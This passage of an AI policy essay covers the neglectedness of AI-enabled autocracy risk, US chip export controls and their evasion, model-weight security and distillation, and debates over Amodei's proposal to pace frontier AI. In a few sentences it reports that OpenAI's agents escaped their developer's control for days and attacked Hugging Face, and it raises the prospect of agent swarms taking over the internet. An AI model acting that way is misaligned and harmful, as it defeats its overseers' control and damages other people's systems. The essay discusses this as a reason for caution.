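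He replies that none of these institutions is really thinking about lock-in. The quotations are limited evidence, but they support him. The politicians want to beat China, which could mean richer companies, a stronger army or more influence abroad, and none of them mentions in these remarks a government that nobody could ever remove.

A policy can still reduce a risk that policymakers never considered. If keeping ahead of China prevents the CCP from dominating the world, it does so even if Congress was thinking only about the next election. This argument holds for the risk of foreign conquest, which is therefore much less neglected than the number of specialists suggests.

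A larger American lead is a poor answer to the rest of the risk. It would not stop the CCP from using the AI it already has to entrench itself at home, and it would make a coup in the United States more dangerous. Concern about China can also get in the way of protections against a coup, because a government that mainly wants to be first may treat limits on its own use of AI as just another delay. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that talk of an arms race has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation at home. At the Senate hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

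### Who should get the next dollar?

Neglectedness matters because early money usually does more good than later money. The first researchers on a problem can take the most promising projects, and later ones have to choose from what is left. A common model of this is *logarithmic returns*, in which each doubling of the money spent on a problem does the same amount of good.

Suppose a problem has size *s*, tractability *t* and current funding *x*. The total good done is *ts* × ln(*x*), so the next dollar adds *ts*/*x*. If two problems are equally tractable, the next dollar does more good on the one with the higher ratio of size to funding. A problem a tenth as large as the other should therefore get the next dollar only if it has less than a tenth of the funding.

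The table applies this to autocratic control and loss of control, assuming that loss of control receives $1 billion a year and the work of 1,100 people. The ratios from the comparison of the two risks are about 1.4 in the pessimistic case for autocracy, 12 in the cautious case, and 30 when comparing Ord's estimate for misaligned AI with Clare's for totalitarianism.

| Size of loss of control relative to autocratic control | Autocratic control deserves the next dollar if it has less than | It deserves the next worker if it has fewer than |
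|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | $710 million | 790 people |
| 10 times | $100 million | 110 people |
| 12 times | $83 million | 92 people |
| 30 times | $33 million | 37 people |

A few dozen people is well below the first three thresholds and about equal to the last. Total funding is unclear, but if Longview made 20 grants of $1 million a year, those grants and the whole Future of Life Institute programme would come to $24 million, which is below every threshold. On these figures, work aimed directly at AI-enabled autocracy deserves more money even if loss of control is a much larger risk.

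The answer changes if related spending counts. Adding the top of Clare's range, $100 million, would put autocratic control above all but the first threshold. Adding 0.1% of NATO's military budgets would put it above all four. The argument that the risk is neglected therefore holds only for work that existing institutions are not doing, such as finding out how a regime might keep an AI's goals fixed, or preventing one person from commanding an automated army. It does not extend to reports on why America must beat China, since many already exist.

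Tractability can also change the answer. If a dollar spent on preventing autocratic control achieved only a third as much as one spent on preventing loss of control, the thresholds would fall by two-thirds, and the lowest would be $11 million. That ratio may be realistic for efforts to change how the Chinese government uses AI, but it seems too pessimistic for audits and limits on military AI in democracies, where the people proposing them can testify, sue and vote.

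The thresholds also rise as other funding grows. If loss of control is ten times as large a risk, $17 million a year for autocratic control would have matched Coefficient Giving's 2024 spending in proportion to risk, but matching its 2026 spending would take $100 million. Power concentration could therefore have become relatively more neglected over those two years, even though work on it gained its first specialists and grant programmes.

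The formula is least reliable when funding is very low, because it makes the first few dollars look almost infinitely valuable. In practice, the first projects might be badly chosen or give a would-be dictator useful ideas. Hadshar ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, but advises most people to keep it in mind rather than work on it directly for now. She thinks working on it directly is probably the best option for those who are well placed to help.

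## Can democracies keep a lead by denying chips and models to rivals?

Governments that act on the danger from foreign autocracies mostly try to keep democracies ahead in AI and to stop rivals from getting the chips and models they need to catch up. This might prevent an autocracy from dominating other countries, but it can only delay AI-assisted repression in China, because a country two years behind gets the same tools two years later.

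### From *Situational Awareness* to the 2028 paper

Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 that AGI was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence soon after, and that democracies had to get there first. He thought American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal whatever it needed to catch up. He wanted much tighter security, datacentres in America or allied democracies rather than the Gulf, and eventually a project run with the government. Once it was clear that America would win, he thought, it could offer its rivals a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on the technology.

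Amodei proposed something similar that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under what he called an *entente* strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracy seemed to have won.

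Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, lists specific requests based on this strategy. It describes two scenarios for 2028, when the company expects transformative AI to exist.

In the better scenario, the US government has tightened its controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing. This lead gives democracies time to set the rules. Chinese AI companies have few foreign customers outside a small group of autocracies.

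In the worse version, Chinese models are only a few months behind, much as they are now. But China uses its AI far more widely than it does today, in its economy, its armed forces and its hacking operations, and in cheap datacentres that Huawei and Alibaba run abroad. The company's summary of the paper describes China as "even overtaking America", but that does not happen in the scenario itself.

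Anthropic asks governments for three things:

1. Stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese companies' use of foreign datacentres, and close gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines.
2. Restrict access to American models and punish distillation.
3. Promote exports of American AI, so that other countries do not come to depend on China's.

### Is a lead of 12 to 24 months realistic?

Anthropic cites an estimate that if America tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. With training compute growing fourfold a year, that would give America a lead of about 21 months if only compute mattered, which is well within the target.

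But the same calculation greatly overstates America's present lead, which is probably three to nine months. Raising America's compute advantage over China to 11 times would add about two months if the advantage is now nine times, or about seven months if it is five times. The total lead would then be 5 to 16 months. Tighter chip controls might therefore extend the lead to the bottom of Anthropic's target range, but probably not to the top.

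The rest would have to come from stopping distillation, which would work only if distillation explains much of why Chinese models trail by less than Chinese chips do. If the main reasons are talent and published research, export controls will not remove them. Anthropic reasonably argues that compute also produces better algorithms, because laboratories need it to run experiments. As AI systems do more of the research, an advantage in compute could make the lead grow faster than this calculation allows.

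### How the controls work

American export controls are based mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of sensitive goods and requires a licence to send them to certain destinations. It reviews applications either with a "presumption of denial", which means it normally refuses, or by "case-by-case review", which means it weighs each one. BIS can also add a company to its Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence to sell that company controlled goods. The Justice Department prosecutes smugglers.

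BIS restricts AI chips mainly by their *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area.

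Any threshold encourages companies to design products just below it. The first rules, in October 2022, covered chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections but was otherwise close to an H100, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. A year after the first rules, BIS banned the H800 by dropping the test for connection speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which did much less computing but had fast memory, making it useful for running trained models.

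Controls on chipmaking machines determine how easily China can replace the chips it can't buy. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet machines, and Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling and servicing these. The United States can also control some foreign goods made with American technology. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* extended this approach in late 2024.

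For years these rules had a large gap. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, so Chinese companies could legally rent abroad the Nvidia chips they could not buy.

### The law in December 2026

The rules have become looser in some ways this year and stricter in others.

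| What a Chinese company might want | American rule |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's newest chips, for use in China | Presumption of denial |
| Chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, for use in China | Case-by-case review since January |
| Advanced chips for a subsidiary abroad | Presumption of denial |
| Rented chips in a foreign datacentre | Supplier needs a licence above a threshold, since November |
| A datacentre of its own inside the United States | Legal |
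| A closed model's weights | No specific export control since November |

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the January change. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, limits just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips. Shipments of each product to China cannot exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia sold every H200 the rule allowed, America would have two for every one in China, far below the 11-to-1 advantage in Anthropic's paper.

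The rule treats location oddly. A Chinese company can get case-by-case review for an H200 shipped from America to Beijing, but faces a presumption of denial if it wants the same chip for an office in Singapore. Some people had doubted that the restriction on foreign offices was in force. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS confirmed on 31 May that exports to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences, and Trump administration officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap in the rules.

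So far Beijing has limited the January rule's effect. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) reports that China has put up its own barriers to Nvidia's chips to promote domestic suppliers. Nvidia has told investors not to expect any revenue from datacentre products in China.

The November rule is much stricter. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a datacentre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, less than 1% of Huawei's Horinger site, so the rule permits small jobs but not the training of a frontier model. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work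 between linked datacentres. Those that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks buyers are unusually likely to pass them on. It exempts American-headquartered companies that file monthly reports, as well as the recommendation systems of online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for a regulation that BIS has to enforce.

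Congress may soon add more export limits. The text of the House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that it now contains three bills limiting exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and that Congress is on track to pass them within days. As first introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would have let Congress block chip sales to adversaries, and the Chip Security Act would have required a way to check where exported chips are.

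China is also drafting export controls. AsiaOne reported in October 2026 that the commerce ministry had proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites or apps. It would also exempt technology that is already public, so foreigners could keep the Chinese open-weight models they have already downloaded.

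### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

Export controls clearly limit China's supply of chips. Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, and Anthropic cites a projection of 2% for 2027. If Nvidia's output doubled in that time, Huawei's would not have grown. The effect on Chinese models is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited chips.

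Anthropic reports that leaders of the top Chinese laboratories name compute as a main constraint and blame export controls for it. One executive at a large cloud company said the effect of supplying American chips would be "huge, really huge", and dismissed the worry that importing them would slow China's progress towards making its own. Anthropic discounts Chinese officials' claims that the controls are futile, since the officials may want to persuade Washington to drop them. But a company that wants Beijing to let in more Nvidia chips also has a reason to stress how badly it needs them, and a laboratory that is behind has a reason to blame its equipment. Even so, it would be surprising if all the executives were wrong about their main bottleneck.

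The usual argument that the controls will backfire is that they spur China's **domestic chipmaking**. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called them "a failure" in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Customers Nvidia loses may buy from Huawei, whose engineers learn from the extra orders. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, and that China still can't make enough advanced ones.

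Beijing's response to the January rule supports Anthropic on this point. When Washington offered to consider H200 sales, China discouraged its companies from buying. If Beijing will protect Huawei from Nvidia anyway, American controls affect Huawei's sales less than Huang suggests. This argument is weaker for the period before Beijing put up barriers, and it doesn't show that China will always stay behind. Controls on chipmaking machines also matter more here than controls on chips, because Huawei can't fill extra orders if its suppliers lack the machines to make the chips.

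**Evasion** is the better-supported objection. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million of them. They would provide slightly more computing power than Huawei will produce in 2026.

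Public trade data provides part of the evidence. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. This explains the gap, which doesn't prove a crime, since many of these servers are ordinary. But the ones arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips.

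Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips, so most of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate must be based on earlier years, other routes or the firm's private data, which it sells to subscribers. The public figures still imply far more smuggling than the one $160 million case in which a businessman has pleaded guilty. Anthropic cites a larger case, in which prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. In late November the government blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose chips investigators had been trying to trace. Nvidia denies allowing anyone to evade the controls.

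People would not pay smugglers for chips if Huawei's were nearly as good, so the smuggling that critics cite as evidence that the controls don't work also suggests that the controlled chips are hard to replace. The controls have probably cost Chinese laboratories a lot of money and delayed them by some months, and better enforcement would probably have increased both effects.

The November rule should provide better evidence. According to the *Financial Times*, which Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that datacentres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused loans for such projects. If Chinese models fall further behind during 2027, chips were probably a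 large part of why they had kept close. If they don't, talent, published research, distillation or new ways round the rules must matter more.

### Protecting the models themselves

Chip controls achieve little against a rival that can steal a finished model. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of compute, but a thief who copies its weights needs only enough chips to run it.

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to deal with part of this through a BIS rule that added export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not open-weight ones. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights. Its removal has a limited effect on theft, because export licensing can stop a company from sending its weights to a datacentre in a risky country but cannot stop a spy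 from stealing them.

Protection against spies depends mostly on the AI companies. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, defines five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Reaching that level means giving very few people access to the weights, encrypting the weights, checking hardware for tampering and restricting how much data can leave the building. These measures slow researchers down, so a company in a close race has a reason to delay them. Governments could require a minimum level, help vet staff, or share intelligence about attacks. Publishing a model's weights ends this protection, and no later rule can take back copies that people have already downloaded.

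Distillation needs a different response, because those who copy a model this way never get access to its weights. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that distilling a model through fraudulent accounts is illegal, and it wants the government to make it easier for labs to warn one another about it. The White House has issued a memo on distillation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved a bill.

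An American law would be hard to enforce against a lab in Beijing, though the government could blacklist the lab or cut off its American suppliers. Companies can check customers' identities and close suspicious accounts, though doing so causes some trouble for legitimate users. This gets harder if Anthropic's third request succeeds, because selling American AI worldwide creates far more accounts to check. A company could avoid distillation entirely by keeping its best model to itself, but that would give a few executives and officials exclusive access, one of the conditions that make an AI-enabled coup easier.

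### Should democracies pursue this strategy at all?

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, attacked the entente strategy in an October 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that companies are on course to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. If so, a democratic coalition that won the race would lose control of its AI just as an autocracy would, and would never gain the military superiority Amodei hopes for. Tegmark wanted the United States and China each to adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest, and to build powerful but controllable tools instead of AGI.

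The 2026 incidents make his premise more plausible, since OpenAI could not control hundreds of its own agents for days. But his argument is much stronger against racing than against denying chips to rivals. Keeping H200s out of China does not require an American company to train anything faster. Someone who thinks AGI is too dangerous to build could support chip controls because they leave fewer developers able to build it.

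Anthropic replies that a close race is itself dangerous, because companies with a rival just behind them will release models sooner and governments will hesitate to regulate. A larger lead would let the leader be more cautious, if it chose to. But the paper contains no commitment by anyone to do so, and in its better scenario the American lead is still growing in 2028. China might also respond to being denied chips and models by racing harder, or by doing something more drastic.

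Other critics are concerned about **global membership**. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of a UN advisory body, found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven international AI agreements and initiatives it examined. A club of democracies can set rules for its own members, but an escaped AI system or a pathogen designed with an open-weight model would not stop at their borders. Since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, rules that leave out China would miss much of the problem.

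Anthropic says it supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, and that these talks will go best when America has a large lead. The early history of nuclear weapons gives some reason to doubt that a lead helps. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries limited their strategic missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. One refusal doesn't prove that a lead always hinders agreement, but Anthropic gives no example of a lead helping.

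The strategy also needs allies, and the present rules may put some of them off. Amodei's coalition was supposed to attract more and more countries by sharing the benefits of AI. The November rule puts Brazil and Indonesia, two of the world's largest democracies, on a list of places too risky to receive chips without a licence, but exempts American companies operating there. A Brazilian cloud company could reasonably conclude that the rule protects its American competitors as well as national security.

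**Commercial interests** affect the whole debate. All three of Anthropic's requests would help its business, because they would limit its Chinese competitors' access to chips, stop them from copying its models and promote its products abroad. Anthropic can cite the several hundred million dollars in revenue that Amodei says it gave up by cutting off firms linked to the CCP, but a company that expects to compete with those firms might make the same choice for business reasons.

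Chip sellers have an interest in supplying rivals. Nvidia would like to sell to China, and it is well connected in Washington. *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) reports that Nvidia gave $25 million towards President Trump's ballroom, and that Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, its chief executive, after the board removed him in November. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of spending years raising profits "by putting America's national security at risk". The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, was nearly as hostile, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

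Scott also told the hearing that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". Anthropic disagrees in its paper, saying the competition has no point after which one side has conclusively won. If the company is right, democracies would have to defend a 12-month lead every year against smugglers, spies and Chinese engineers, and would need the cooperation of chip companies that lose money by helping.

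## Can democracies slow down for safety without losing the lead?

A lead helps with safety only if the country that holds it is willing to give up some of it. While an American company takes longer to test a model, its Chinese rivals keep working, so a measure that reduces the risk of losing control of AI may also increase the chance that an autocracy takes the lead. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown anyway. Much of the argument since then has been about how much America can slow down without losing its lead.

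### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asks companies to improve their models more slowly, without stopping training, so that safety work can keep up. In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

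Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. Since roughly the summer, AI has advanced much faster, mainly because AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to work on alignment.

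His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts, such as METR's, the kind of access its employees have. They check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
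3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that everyone complies.

Under the plan's condition, which Bauschard calls the "China clause", democracies can slow down only by the size of their companies' lead over projects linked to the CCP. Amodei warns that if they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead, take the alignment risks that American companies were avoiding and, if those risks didn't materialize, dominate democracies militarily.

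Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming it will obey Beijing. This criticism is not quite fair, since Amodei mentions both possibilities, but Bauschard is right that Amodei gives little argument for the military half of his warning.

### How much time can a lead buy?

Suppose American models are six months ahead and Chinese companies never slow down. If the Americans stopped completely, they would lose their lead in six months. If they continued at half the Chinese speed, it would last a year, and at three-quarters, two years. However they spread out the delay, they could reach a given level of capability at most six months later than planned and still get there first.

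Amodei hopes to gain a year or two by slowing down. The current American lead is probably three to nine months, and his own estimate is not much higher. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead" of Chinese models. Slowing down without losing the lead would therefore give him, at best, the low end of the range he wants.

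In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) makes a stronger version of this criticism. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that America is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

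Writers also disagree about when to use the lead. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues that if nobody can get a global pause, companies that care about alignment should save their joint lead until the last moment. They could then study models close to superintelligence, and would learn more from them than from today's models. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends an earlier, more limited pause, in which one company would stop its capabilities research, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed.

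Saving the lead until the end requires companies to know how big it is. Estimates of the current lead differ by six months, and a company that thought it had nine months but had only three would be overtaken a third of the way through its safety work. Irving's pause risks less, because it could end after a few weeks.

### Does America have compute to spare?

In his Forethought analysis, Parrack argues that all this measures the wrong kind of lead. He considers pacing, which means running AI research below full speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories devote to it, while they continue to sell and use their models. He assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks only whether the United States can do it without losing its lead. He concludes that it can, because America's durable advantage is having about nine times China's compute.

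American compute is divided among several companies, so a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. The gain is smaller than 3.5 because researchers can't run everything in parallel. The square root of 3.5 is 1.87, so his figures imply roughly:

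research speed = √(research compute)

If the Chinese laboratory has one unit of compute and spends all of it on research, an American laboratory with 3.5 units has these options:

| Share of its compute moved to safety and security | Research compute left | Research speed (Chinese laboratory = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 43% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 71% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 0.8 |

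The laboratory could give up 71% of its research compute and still match its rival. Because research speed scales with the square root of compute, the first cuts slow research the least, and moving 20% of the compute to safety lowers research speed by only 11%. Parrack suggests that America could use twice as much compute for research as China, extend its lead and devote the rest to safety and security.

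However, the formula also implies that the American lead should already be growing quickly. A laboratory that works 1.9 times as fast as its rival pulls ahead by more than ten months of the rival's research every year. The measured gap has not grown like this, and in cybersecurity it has shrunk since 2025. Either extra compute adds less speed than Parrack thinks, or Chinese companies make up the difference by copying.

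If copying is the reason, its effect is easy to estimate. Let *s* be the American laboratory's speed relative to the Chinese one's own research, and let copying close a fraction *k* of the remaining gap each month. The gap settles at:

lag in months = (1 − 1/*s*) / *k*

With *s* at 1.87 and a lag of seven months, *k* is a little under 7%. If the American laboratory moved 43% of its compute to safety, the lag would eventually fall to 4.4 months. If it moved 71%, its research speed would only match China's, and copying would eventually reduce the lag to zero. This would happen slowly, and after a year at equal speed the American laboratory would still be about six months ahead.

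But if better security halved the rate of copying, a laboratory that moved 43% of its compute would end up almost nine months ahead, further than it is now. This supports another of Parrack's arguments, that pacing gives laboratories time to protect their models from spies, and that without that protection their lead is "functionally illusory". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that slowing the American frontier also slows China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

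### Three ways the argument could fail

Parrack asks what would happen if China pooled its compute and America couldn't. The worry is realistic, because CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that China launched a national network in 2022 to share computing power across the country. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and America matched it, America would have 17 times as much left for everything else as China (8.5 units against 0.5). He says each leading American laboratory could do the matching with a small fraction of its own compute.

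That seems too optimistic. At nine to one, China has at most a tenth of the world's compute, so half of that is at most 5%. By the AI Futures Project's estimates of each company's share, Google could match that with a third of its compute, but OpenAI would need at least half of its own, and possibly all of it. American companies could pool their chips too, but that would make a coup easier.

Another danger is that export controls fail while America is slowing down. Parrack's argument is quite sensitive to the ratio of American to Chinese compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives America 77% of the world's compute and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to one. At that ratio, an American laboratory could move 60% of its compute to safety before it fell to its rival's speed. If the gap between individual laboratories shrank in proportion to the national one, the American laboratory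 could move just under half at five to one. At two to one, it would have less compute than its Chinese counterpart and could not spare any.

The last objection Parrack addresses is that America might lose its lead by accident. He answers that even if the two countries' models were equally good, America could run nine times as many AI workers as China, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. An American laboratory three months behind could also catch up in about three and a half months by working at 1.9 times the speed of its Chinese rival.

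But the figure of 1.9 assumes equally capable models. If AI systems were doing most of the research, a Chinese laboratory with better models would have better researchers, which could cancel out America's extra chips. An accidental loss of the lead would therefore be hardest to reverse during the rapid self-improvement that worries Amodei. Extra AI workers would also do less to offset China's advantage in factories and robots, which matter for weapons.

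### What would safety measures cost in speed?

Ordinary safety rules would cost very little. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the main American bills of 2025, which required companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities. He put testing at about $25 million, or 0.1% of a $25 billion training run. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. He guessed that outside audits and tracking the location of chips might add another 1%.

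A tenfold compute advantage would then become 9.8-fold. With training compute growing fourfold a year, losing 2% amounts to a delay of about five days. Even if Alexander's estimate were ten times too low, the delay would be about two months. He compares this with selling China advanced chips freely, which the Institute for Progress projected would cut America's advantage in newly added compute to about two to one. He argues that politicians who oppose safety rules because of China but support chip sales have their priorities backwards.

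Alexander's estimate doesn't cover deliberate slowing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation to make his ideas binding on American companies. He suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Lifland has modelled the effects of this and of two steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

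| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to training its next model | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research |
| 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement | About 2 months until AI can do all AI research |

The six-week delay achieves little in this model because Anthropic's other research continues, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The longest wait would push back the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If China did not slow down too, that could use up all of a three-month lead, or about half of a nine-month lead.

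Pacing might also prevent delays. Parrack notes that OpenAI has lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If more careful work would have avoided those setbacks, some pacing would cause no net delay. This is plausible for short waits, but having fewer accidents cannot make up for many months of deliberate delay.

### What companies have done since

Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's first essay within days. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord has recommended similar arrangements for the whole industry. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company has also paused model launches. It delayed training its next model mainly to improve alignment and protect the model's weights. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in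 a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Critics thought this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85 km/h. Even if reaching a critical level took six more generations of Claude, as he supposes, the 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

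Others object to Anthropic setting the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition encourages recklessness, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit for the whole industry could help the leader stay in front. When Anthropic earlier suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". The training delay is some evidence against his view, since Anthropic accepted it without requiring its competitors to do the same. Amodei now wants rules that a government would enforce, which partly answers Karpf's objection.

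### Washington and Beijing

The US government mostly responded by pointing to competition with China. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, citing Reuters, reports that President Trump likened AI's critics to "very negative forces" who imagine things that won't happen. Asked about a slowdown, he said America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that America had to stay ahead. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge and that companies could regulate themselves.

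Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. A slowdown longer than America's lead would fit the title's description, but Amodei's condition rules one out. Johnson also argued against something Amodei had not proposed, since Amodei himself rejects a moratorium. On Brookings' podcast *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan discussed a different concern, whether fear of runaway AI is distracting people from more immediate threats.

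Chinese officials and state media criticized Amodei's slowdown plan. The foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). An editorial in the state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). The commerce ministry called it proof that America wants "technological hegemony", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

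Chinese researchers made more specific objections. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei admits that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while trying to hold China back and widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. These comments appeared in a state newspaper, and China would benefit from looser chip controls, but the two aims Xiang describes are in tension, because the larger the lead America tries to keep, the less Beijing gains from an agreement that preserves it.

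There was some cooperation despite the hostility. In his second essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### When does pacing lower both risks?

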